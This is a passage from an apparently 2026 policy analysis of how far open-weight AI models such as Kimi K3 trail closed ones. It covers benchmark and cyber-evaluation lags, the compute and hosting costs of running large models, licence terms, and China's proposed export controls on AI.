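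Small differences between such estimates mean little. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. But the margin of error ran from 148 to 159. A score of 148 would have put K2.6 eight months behind, while 159 would have put it ahead of every closed model then on sale. Some of the error probably shifts all the models' scores together, which would narrow the range. Even so, the change in Epoch's estimate of the lag from three months to four (7 index points to 8) could easily be noise.

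### Why the estimates differ

Developers can train for the tests, which can make a model's lag look shorter than it is. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about level with two-month-old closed models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's benchmarks, some of which had never been public, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% on competition mathematics, as well as almost any model. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American companies to lead, but it had committed to its list of tests in advance.

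The pattern extends beyond one model. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that developers can raise a public score by building practice tasks that closely mimic the test. Closed developers can do this too, so the smaller gap on public benchmarks suggests only that open developers do it more or gain more from it.

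Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the scores. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud chips it set up itself, and checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's own results. It still found an eight-month lag, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain all of it.

In hacking, open models lag further behind on longer tasks. On 70 short tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes this as a sign that open models generalise less well than their scores suggest. AISI treats the network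 result as weaker evidence, since it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking had narrowed by mid-2026. Mantell and Stewart report a lag of 6 to 7 months for October, which might mean it widened again, but their index uses different tests, and some of its scores are based on only a few tests.

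Measuring the lag in months can also hide a big difference in what models can do. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI asked it to build attacks on 41 flaws in browser software, and none of its attacks could run arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws. That April, AISI had recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so there was more progress than usual in those three months. K3 was not harmless, though, as it completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

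### Models that outsiders haven't seen

All these lags are measured from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had the model for months. Cloutier and colleagues write that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training before releasing it. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. If Anthropic had also held Fable 5.1 for 114 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would be 178 days counted from the end of training, instead of 64 counted from release. Because such delays are not new, they distort the size of the lag more than its trend.

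The right starting date for measuring the lag depends on the concern. Someone who fears that a company or government will use a model in secret should count from the end of training. Someone who wants to know how long defenders have to prepare should count from when they first get access. The months between those dates lengthen the holder's lead without giving anyone else time to prepare.

### Work that older models already do well

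For many ordinary uses, the lag matters less than it might seem from the figures. Once an open model is good enough for translation or tutoring, a better closed model makes little difference. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, surveyed 1,411 developers who used or had used them. Only 17% named poor performance as a challenge, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure.

Mozilla also claims that open and closed models both manage tasks that take a person under eight hours, and that neither manages tasks over twelve. This is too generous, since the underlying figures give the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time, a rate few employers would accept in work such as bookkeeping. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its own office, the closed ones did best on coding and data analysis, and the open ones struggled even with those.

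The lag also depends on the user's hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be three months behind for a company that can rent a rack of chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that someone with a single consumer graphics card waited up to a year for frontier performance.

For hacking, official tests may overstate the lag that most people experience. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do, but the public can't buy them in that form. Criminals may find, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, that a weaker open model is more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

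Older models are least adequate against an opponent who has a newer one. If a state uses the newest model to find flaws in a newspaper's computers, the newspaper's technicians need one nearly as good, even if last year's model still drafts letters well.

### The same months for both sides

A short lag makes open weights a better hedge. If open models are three months behind closed ones, a newspaper can soon search its own systems for most of the flaws that a state with a closed model could have found. If the lag is two years, the newspaper's tool may miss nearly all of them. But a three-month lag may also leave a water company only three months to fix its flaws before criminals get the same tool.

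AISI calls the lag "preparation time". Suppose defenders take five months on average to finish their repairs, and those who haven't finished have the same chance of finishing each month. Then 86% will be ready after ten months, 75% after seven and 55% after four. In the two-period model, a shorter lag raises both h (the protection against entrenchment) and D (the harm from a dangerous model). Toner's adaptation buffer and the supporters' fallback therefore depend on the same lag, and any policy that changes it for one purpose also changes it for the other.

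The value of preparation time is hard to judge afterwards, because if little harm follows a release, the head start may have worked or may have been unnecessary. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had become public in April. He had argued that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level and that little had changed in the month or so after its release. By late October, after a run of critical software flaws, he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. GLM-5.3's release was an imperfect test, since Mantell and Stewart put the model at 160 on Epoch's hacking index, below Mythos Preview's 165, and defenders had had months to prepare by then.

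### If AI speeds up the leader's research

Open models can stay the same number of months behind closed ones while falling further behind in capability. Suppose a closed developer is four months ahead of its open followers when its AI triples the speed of its research. Over the next four months, the developer makes as much progress as it would have made in twelve at the old pace. If the followers are still four months behind at the end of that period, they trail by all of that progress.

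Whether they would remain four months behind depends on how much their own research speeds up. The table shows how the lead, measured in months of progress at the old pace, changes after the leader's research triples in speed.

| What the followers' research does | Lag after 4 months | Lead after 4 months | Lag after 12 months | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples at the same time | 1.3 | 4 | 1.3 | 4 |
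| Triples four months later | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Doubles four months later | 4 | 12 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Never speeds up | 4 | 12 | 9.3 | 28 |

In the last three rows, the lag is still four months when the lead has already tripled. The lag has not changed because the followers are still reaching levels the leader passed before it sped up. A government that watched only the published lag would get no warning until the fifth month, or later if the leader kept its new models secret. In the first row, the lag falls by two-thirds while the lead stays the same, which supporters of open weights could mistake for catching up.

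Something like what the first row describes may already have happened. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took about 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era. Over the same period, the average time between leading closed releases fell from 120 days to 51. Open developers caught up after about two more closed releases in the first case and nearly three in the second. Measured in releases, they gained no ground, although some releases are bigger advances than others.

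Followers are likely to speed up too, because they can do research with their own open models or rented closed ones, and they can learn from the leader's results which ideas are worth trying. Cloutier and colleagues think no method stays secret for long, especially with distillation. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones, which would mean open models are catching up.

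All of this assumes that the leader sells its best model. A developer whose AI tripled the speed of its research might prefer to keep that AI to itself, and then nobody else could rent it or train on its answers. Distillation may already have a similar limit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at building attacks, plausibly because a model can't learn from answers that the model it is trained on refuses to give. Research also needs chips for experiments, and Chinese developers have trouble getting them. Followers might therefore double their speed while the leader tripled its own. After a year, they would be behind by 20 months of progress at the old pace, though the published lag would be less than seven months.

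## What besides the weights is needed to have power

Moonshot had Kimi K3's weights before anyone else, but within three days of unveiling the model it was turning away new subscribers because it didn't have enough chips. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei wrote that open-weight models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". For a model as large as K3, the need for compute greatly affects who can use it and what they can use it for.

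A regional newspaper that downloads K3 to investigate its government also needs chips to run the model, somebody who can set it up, and software that lets the model open documents and search company registers. To make K3 better at reading land records, the newspaper needs a collection of those records and money for further training. Its findings will have little effect unless readers see them, perhaps through an app store or social network that someone else owns. The government can download the same weights and probably has more of all these other resources.

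David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a structural version of this argument in Nature in 2024. They examined the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power behind "open" AI, and concluded that openness lets people inspect, reuse and extend a model but does not by itself disturb the concentration of power in the industry. Models and data centres have grown enormously since then, and K3 illustrates the argument with current figures.

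### The cost of one copy

K3 fits on a desktop hard drive, but to answer at a useful speed it has to be loaded into the fast memory attached to AI chips. It consists largely of 896 sub-networks called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token (a word or part of a word). That keeps the amount of computation per token fairly small. But the next token may need any of the experts, so the operator has to keep them all in fast memory.

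Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run K3, according to *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (2026), which the Chinese writer 快刀青衣 wrote in response to readers who hoped to run the free model at home. The article estimates that the chips cost about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts.

The recommendation is for running K3 efficiently, and the minimum is much lower. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and needs at least 16 chips if they are the older B200s. Spheron, which rents out chips, gives a configuration with 32 of the even older H100s.

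In October 2026, Thunder Compute found that renting a B300 on demand cost $7.10 to $17.80 an hour. Eight of them would cost $57 to $142 an hour, or about $500,000 to $1.25 million for a year of continuous use. A national newspaper could probably afford that, but a village clinic couldn't.

One copy of a model can do several jobs at once. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how a small, self-funded hosting company tested the model on several kinds of machine. A single machine with eight B300 GPUs handled 16 simultaneous requests, each with about 8,000 tokens of new input, and generated at least 32 tokens a second for every user, which is faster than most people read.

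Umans had no partnership with Moonshot and no advance access, but it had K3 running on the day of release, using free software from vLLM and a similar project, SGLang. It opened K3 to all its customers within a week. For a firm that already runs models, finding skilled staff seems to be a smaller obstacle than getting chips, though a newspaper would probably have to hire someone to do the work.

### One machine against a data centre

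Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, so dividing them by 32 gives roughly the number of K3 copies each developer could have run.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Copies of K3 | Range for copies (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 54,000 | 39,000 to 68,000 |
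| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 49,000 | 32,000 to 80,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 37,000 | 26,000 to 54,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 31,000 | 19,000 to 51,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 19,000 | 17,000 to 22,000 |

These figures are only a guide to scale. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that an H100-equivalent measures calculations per second, whereas memory determines how many copies of a model fit. The companies also run their own models, and Moonshot AI acknowledged in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trailed the best of those at launch. The estimates are also a year old, and OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025.

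OpenAI can't easily use all its chips for its own purposes, because about half of its compute in 2025 went to inference for around a billion users. With only the other half, it could still run about 27,000 copies of the model for each one the newspaper runs.

That ratio mattered less when models only answered questions, because people had to read the answers. A company with a few thousand employees couldn't have made much use of 27,000 copies. Agents can carry out a task and pass the result to other agents, so the amount of work done depends more on how many are running. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* describes an earlier Moonshot model that coordinates 300 sub-agents. Running 300 K3 agents at the rate Umans measured would take 19 machines and cost $1,100 to $2,700 an hour. At the same rate, OpenAI's 27,000 copies could run more than 400,000 agents.

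Running many copies of a model helps most with work that divides into independent pieces, such as surveillance. Suppose a government wants K3 to read everything that 50 million people write, at 2,000 tokens per person per day. At full capacity, Umans' single machine took in about 640 million tokens a day, so the job would need about 160 machines and cost roughly $80 million to $200 million a year. Many governments could pay that, and the free download would save them the cost of developing a model.

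The newspaper's job is much smaller because it watches only a few hundred officials. Its one machine could read a leaked archive of 600 million tokens in about a day. The ratio of copies therefore exaggerates the government's advantage in this case, though not in a contest where each side has to outdo the other.

Agents also still need supervision. The investor Tunguz, discussing OpenAI's figures on its own researchers, writes that a 40-fold rise in spending on compute bought only three times as many hours of work. More than half of successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, October 2025) estimated that the company had enough compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks.

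If agents come to need less help, having more chips will translate more directly into getting more work done. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected a leading company to be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. That forecast assumes very fast progress, but even with far fewer or slower copies, the company would get much more done than the newspaper.

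### Amodei's argument about hardware

In August 2026, Amodei argued on X that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the regulations say, because of scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more compute. He was replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who had accused Anthropic of wanting only itself and the American government to decide who gets powerful AI. Amodei wrote that open weights help a little but "shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips". He thought these were roughly the frontier labs, and perhaps the hardware providers.

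As in July, he preferred rules that burden the leaders more than those catching up. He compared good institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks answered that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize". But publishing the weights does not change who controls the chips, so this does not answer Amodei's point about hardware.

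Amodei's argument is also incomplete, because he shows only that open weights are not enough to disperse power, not that a society would be no worse off without them. If a few companies hold most of the chips anyway, closed weights give them exclusive control of the models as well. Amodei runs one of those companies. His rules, like other schemes that rely on a regulator, would fail if a ruler took control of the regulator.

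The data only partly fit his claim. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, which could in principle rent it to someone else. Epoch AI finds that ownership is more concentrated than use, with five companies owning 71% of the total.

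However, the labs' share of compute is growing. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the total. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch doubts that growth at this pace can last without drastic economic changes, but Amodei's description could become more accurate even if growth slows.

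### Software, users and further training

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that power is moving from models to the agentic harness, the software around a model that determines what it can access, remember and do. The same open model can run a scam-call operation or a nurses' advice line, depending on the harness. He compares users of closed harnesses to farmers who own their tractors but can't repair them because the manufacturer controls the software.

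If the newspaper's assistant has built up two years of notes on sources and documents in a format that only one company's harness can read, the paper could swap the model inside the harness in an afternoon and still be unable to leave the company. Krikorian recommends open harnesses, portable storage for the assistant's memory, and a second model kept ready for use.

Krikorian's main evidence is that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but receive about 4% of the revenue, so they earn roughly a twelfth as much as closed models for the same amount of work. He attributes this to closed wrappers that are hard to leave. A simpler explanation is that many hosts sell access to identical weights and competition between them lowers the price, which is what supporters of open weights want. The low income could still make it harder for open developers to train their next models.

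The harness is mainly a source of vendor lock-in, but it would matter politically if a state ran its police or benefits system on agents, because whoever set the agents' permissions could decide which orders they carried out. Using an open model would not prevent that if the harness were closed.

Outsiders can at least train K3 further. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports a 12-hour training run that raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. This is good evidence that outsiders can adapt K3, but only weak evidence that they can make it better than the leading models, which had already nearly mastered that competition. To do that, they would have to compete with companies like OpenAI, which planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

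### Ways round the shortage of chips

#### Renting from many hosts

The newspaper doesn't need a machine of its own. Most of the hosts that Willison found charge $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. If the paper uses 40 million tokens of input and 10 million of output a month, it pays $270. At those prices, Umans' B300 machine would process about $129 worth of tokens an hour at full capacity. Even at the cheapest rental price, a private machine would have to be busy about 44% of the time to cost less than paying a host.

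There is also plenty of hardware outside the leading labs. If those labs use less than half of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates were working at the end of 2025, the rest could hold at least 250,000 copies of K3. But much of that hardware is used for other things, such as choosing which posts and adverts people see. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that clusters of chips were hard to rent.

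Renting protects the newspaper well against a single greedy or unhelpful host, but less well against a government, which can order every host in the country to drop a customer. The newspaper would then need a foreign host, a way to pay it and an internet connection that the government doesn't block.

#### Smaller models

K3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face's staff used after the break-in at their company. Many open models are small enough to run on a laptop. They are weaker, but a journalist can hide a laptop, whereas a machine that costs half a million dollars a year to rent is usually in someone else's data centre. Small models may therefore be most politically useful where repression is worst.

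#### Falling costs

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If that continued, work that costs $500,000 a year on K3 today would cost about $38,000 after one year and $3,000 after two. Many more organisations could then afford it.

Their rivals' costs would fall too, so the ratio between them would stay about the same. Chips aren't getting cheaper to rent, either. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median price of renting the newest types rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Lower costs would therefore have to come from better models and software.

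#### Public compute

Tan, Vincent and colleagues argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that open models need public infrastructure and institutions to run them, because only a few organisations can currently supply the compute, further training, deployment and oversight.

Scale is also a problem. Kahn mentions a British AI hardware plan worth £1.1 billion. If all of it were spent on chips at the price given in 快刀青衣's article, it would buy roughly 39,000, enough to run 1,200 copies of K3. OpenAI could have run about 45 times as many copies at the end of 2025. 1,200 copies would still be a lot for universities and hospitals, which don't have a billion customers to serve.

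Public compute also has an owner, usually a government. It could work well as a hedge against a company, but a ruler who wanted to silence a university could cut off its access. Dividing the machines among universities, regions and several countries would make that harder, but would probably be less efficient.

### What one machine is enough for

A modest deployment, without chips on OpenAI's scale, is enough when the size of the job doesn't depend on what a rival is doing. Examples are processing a clinic's patient records or the newspaper's leaked archive, and running a university's test for political slant. The security researcher Niels Provos, whose case for open weights Noqta summarises, also mentions recording a model's full reasoning for auditing.

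Open weights give people a starting point, but one machine is not enough to find software flaws faster than a state with thousands of machines, answer a national propaganda campaign message by message, or train K3's successor. These tasks require compute on roughly the same scale as the opponent's.

Some harmful uses also need little computing power. Somebody who wants advice on making a biological weapon may need only a few long conversations with one copy of the AI, although a large hacking campaign would need many agents. In the two-period model, a shortage of chips therefore reduces h, the protection against entrenchment, but may do much less to reduce D, the harm from a dangerous release.

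## Who can stop the supply of open models

The regional newspaper that downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using its copy for as long as it has chips to run it on, but it can't train K3's successor. For that, it depends on one of a handful of companies deciding to publish again. If a government or a rival can influence those decisions, it has some control over the supply of new open models, though not over the copies people already have.

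### How old copies lose their value

By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. If open releases had stopped that day, the lag would reach 458 days by 3 December 2027, even though the files would be the same.

That would hardly matter for translating letters, but the newspaper's technicians would be at a greater disadvantage each month against a state with newer models. An old model also has no information about laws or medicines that came after its training. Its owner can give it newer documents or fine-tune it on them, but that won't make it as capable as newer models.

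The right to leave a supplier also loses value. In the earlier example, the closed supplier could charge the hospital group up to £1.7 million a year because its model was worth £300,000 more to the group than an open one. If open releases stopped and that advantage grew to £600,000, the supplier could charge up to £2 million, its original price. Threatening to leave would then no longer save the group any money.

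Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* compares open models to generic drugs, which push drug companies to cut the price of old medicines and look for profit in new ones. The comparison is good on prices, but it leaves out the legal reason generics keep coming. A drug patent expires on a date fixed by law, after which any manufacturer may copy the drug, but no law obliges an AI developer to publish its old weights.

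### Who publishes the strongest models

Most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies.

| Developer | Open models in 2026 | What it gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attention, and other companies' chips to serve its users |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Attention from investors and possible recruits |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | Much the same as DeepSeek |
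| Alibaba | Some Qwen models | Customers for its cloud business |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | Less dependence on competitors' platforms |
| Amazon | Ergo | A model that its cloud customers can rent |

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that Chinese start-ups have seen how much attention DeepSeek won by publishing R1. They also have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models, and publishing the weights lets other companies do some of the serving. According to the blog Interconnected, some customers won't send sensitive data to machines that a Chinese company controls, so the start-ups can reach them only by letting them run the model elsewhere.

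Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones. A later model, Kimi K3, reached the front page of the New York Times. Advocates of openness at Meta had likewise hoped that it would help their company catch up with its rivals.

Publishing therefore seems to suit companies that are behind. A company that catches up needs publicity less and has more revenue to lose, and its investors will eventually want a return. Interconnected predicts that Moonshot will go public soon, and DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October (Stan 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). A public listing or outside investment doesn't show that a company will stop publishing, but it does make it harder to keep giving the product away.

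Open releases can continue after any one company loses interest in them if new challengers keep appearing. Alderson worries that they won't, because training is getting more expensive and the field could shrink to three Western laboratories and a few Chinese ones. He thinks the Chinese government might merge its laboratories, as it did its railway equipment makers. He also acknowledges that faster hardware might make a good-enough model cheaper to train, which would increase the number of competitors.

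### Two companies that changed course

Starting in 2023, Meta published its Llama models, but it kept Muse Spark closed. Alibaba's Qwen models spread around the world as free downloads, but the company began offering some new versions first, or only, through its own service. Interconnected describes Alibaba's most advanced model as available only on the company's cloud. Alderson took these two cases as evidence that open weights were disappearing.

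Meta then returned to open releases in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, and Amazon published Ergo, so the trend he described had at least partly reversed by the end of the year. Meta's return offers limited reassurance to anyone who needs a dependable supply, because a company that went from open to closed and back in about three years could close again just as quickly.

Alibaba's approach of publishing a good model to attract developers and keeping its best model for paying customers could also become the norm. Companies that did this would still count as open-weight developers, and the number of open releases might even rise. But each company could change the gap between its open and closed models whenever that suited its business.

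### What the licences allow

Downloading a model's weights does not always give someone the right to use them. Developers attach licences, and the terms for commercial users vary greatly.

| Licence | Whom the condition affects | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Anyone who passes on copies | Include the copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | Anyone who passes on copies | Also mark the files they changed |
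| Llama | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model | Ask Meta for a licence, which it may refuse |
| Kimi K2 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display "Kimi K2" prominently |
| Kimi K3 | Hosting businesses with over $20 million in revenue in any 12 months | Reach an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |
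| MiniMax M2.7 | All commercial users | Get permission from MiniMax first |

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache licence. Both are standard software licences that let people use, change and sell the model without asking. Apache also grants permission under the developer's patents, but a user who sues over patents in the same work loses that permission. Under its terms, the copyright permission is irrevocable for users who comply with the licence. The developer can choose a stricter licence for its next model, as some software companies have done with later versions of their programs, but users can keep using the version they have.

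Meta's clause counts users in the month before a model's release, so a start-up that passes 700 million users later doesn't need a new licence for that model. In practice, the clause affects a few of Meta's largest competitors. For everyone else, the main concern is that some of those competitors also run the clouds where smaller firms rent models.

The K2 clause mostly raises questions of principle. When it appeared, some people called it an extra restriction that the definition of open source doesn't permit, and in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Maffulli (2025) asked members of an Open Source Initiative licensing discussion list for their views. A large company might dislike putting a supplier's name on its product, but the requirement doesn't stop it from switching from another supplier to Kimi.

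K3's clause, which Willison quotes in full, counts the total revenue of a company and its affiliates, not just what they earn from hosting. The threshold is $20 million over twelve months, whereas K2's was $20 million a month. The clause also covers derivative works, so a host can't avoid it by fine-tuning K3 and renaming the result. In Interconnected's view, almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds this "comically low" threshold. Companies that run K3 for their own purposes still pay nothing, as long as they don't also sell models as a service.

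#### Which terms weaken the right to leave

Seven hosts offered K3 in its first days. Under this clause, those above the threshold all need Moonshot's agreement, so they are not fully independent suppliers. The clause neither sets a price nor requires Moonshot to agree. If Moonshot refused to renew the agreements, a customer of one host might find that the others had lost K3 too.

A fee would also help closed developers. Suppose Moonshot charged hosts 20% and they passed it on in full. The hospital group's hosting bill would rise from £1.2 million a year to £1.44 million, and the closed supplier could raise its price by the same £240,000 without making it worthwhile for the group to leave. According to Interconnected, Moonshot probably gets a share of the revenue, though the terms aren't public. Most hosts charged the same price as Moonshot, which is consistent with a revenue share but doesn't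 prove there is one.

MiniMax's condition most weakens the right to leave. The hospital group would need permission even to run M2.7 on its own machines, so it would still depend on a supplier that can refuse it. A university doing non-commercial research could still use the model.

#### Whether developers can enforce them

In 2008 an American appeals court held, in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence could infringe copyright. That case was about code that people had written. Training produces a model's weights automatically, and American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a developer may have trouble showing that it owns copyright in them. It could instead argue that a user accepted a contract by downloading the files, but that argument is weaker against someone who got a copy from a third party. Moonshot has a much simpler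 case against a host that has signed a separate agreement.

Detecting violations matters at least as much. A developer can see which models a hosting company sells by reading its website, but has little chance of discovering that an accounting firm runs M2.7 on its own servers. Big companies also tend to obey legally doubtful licences because their lawyers don't want to be the ones to test them in court.

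Licences bind large, visible, law-abiding businesses best, and most customers leaving a closed supplier would move to businesses of that kind. Restrictive terms therefore weaken open weights much more as protection from vendor lock-in than as protection from a dictator. Criminals and dissidents already risking prison won't worry about MiniMax's terms.

### What Beijing has proposed

The number of developers releasing open models matters less to the security of supply than the number of governments they answer to. Suppose five developers each have a one in five chance of giving up open releases in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is about 1 in 3,000. But if one government has power over all five and there is a 10% chance that it stops them that year, the chance of losing all five is at least 10%.

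China's government moved towards a formal system of control on 16 October 2026. Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) reports that the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The public had until 15 November to comment, but a registration requirement took effect at once and lasts until the revised list comes into force. Before transferring or licensing a listed technology abroad, an exporter must register who will receive it, in which country and for what use.

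According to Stan, a model counts as large if its training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations, it has more than 2 trillion parameters, or it is among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, meets the second criterion. The third may matter most in the long run, because even mediocre models will eventually pass any fixed threshold, but there will always be a top ten, and those models do the most to keep open models close to the frontier. Applying this criterion will require someone to decide how to rank models.

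#### What the rules mean for open releases

The controls would not cover models that are already public. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that developers could get automatic licences for future releases. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson says such exports could essentially go ahead as soon as the developer declared them. The ministry presented this as support for open source.

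The rules would still slightly favour closed services. A company that sells foreigners access to a restricted model through an app or a programming interface wouldn't be exporting the technology, so it wouldn't need a licence. It would need one to publish the model's weights, even if one were easy to get. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines would also count as an export. The ministry said that open publication would generally qualify for an automatic licence, but only that lower-risk cases of installation abroad might, such as on a Chinese company's own cloud.

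Some models might not qualify for the automatic licence for open source. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that the ministries would ban the export of models trained on data China classes as core, and restrict those trained on "important" data, whatever their size. Xie and Huang report that the proposed bans also cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps find software flaws would be restricted. A strong general model can probably do some of both. If officials decided that its hacking ability put it in the banned category, the automatic licence wouldn't help its developer.

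The restrictions have not stopped open releases so far. Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. The account has an interest in calming foreign customers, and Stan notes that neither company immediately commented. But EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) also reported that Z.ai's weights were available while the proposal was pending, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after registration began. The registration requirement remains in force after the comment period, until the ministries put a final list into effect.

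The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so. Webster had pointed out in August that Beijing could already do this, by legal or other means. The new licensing system would give officials a record of who is exporting what, and they could tighten it without announcing a ban by changing the conditions for an automatic licence.

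#### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster attributes the government's tolerance partly to the benefits. Open models put Chinese technology into other countries' work, may bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut the high prices of American ones. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing but also for security and control, which Webster reads as a tension the government hasn't resolved. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions a report from the same month that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

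Webster doubts the common prediction that the Chinese Communist Party will turn against open weights because dissidents could use them. He thinks officials are probably right to feel secure. To reach large numbers of Chinese people online, a dissident has to pass several identity checks on platforms that the state monitors. The most capable models also need expensive hardware, and developers train some political discipline into the weights before release.

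A government that watches closely for threats to its rule has let its companies release open models, which is awkward for people who value open weights as a defence against dictatorship. The claim that its officials are confident about this is one analyst's reading, based on conversations with experts, and the officials could be mistaken. Their confidence also depends on internet controls that took years to build, which a new dictator elsewhere might lack.

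Webster thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more plausible reason for a clampdown, and the October proposal's discussion of hacking tools fits that view. If Chinese open models become good enough at hacking to threaten Chinese power stations, Beijing may want to stop their release for the same reason American critics do.

#### If Chinese releases stopped

If Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, developers elsewhere would limit the loss. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If all Chinese releases had ended that day and Amazon had kept up its pace, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have remained the best open model for about 12 weeks, while its lag grew to 177 days. Amazon's newer models would then have overtaken it, and the lag of the best open model would have stopped growing.

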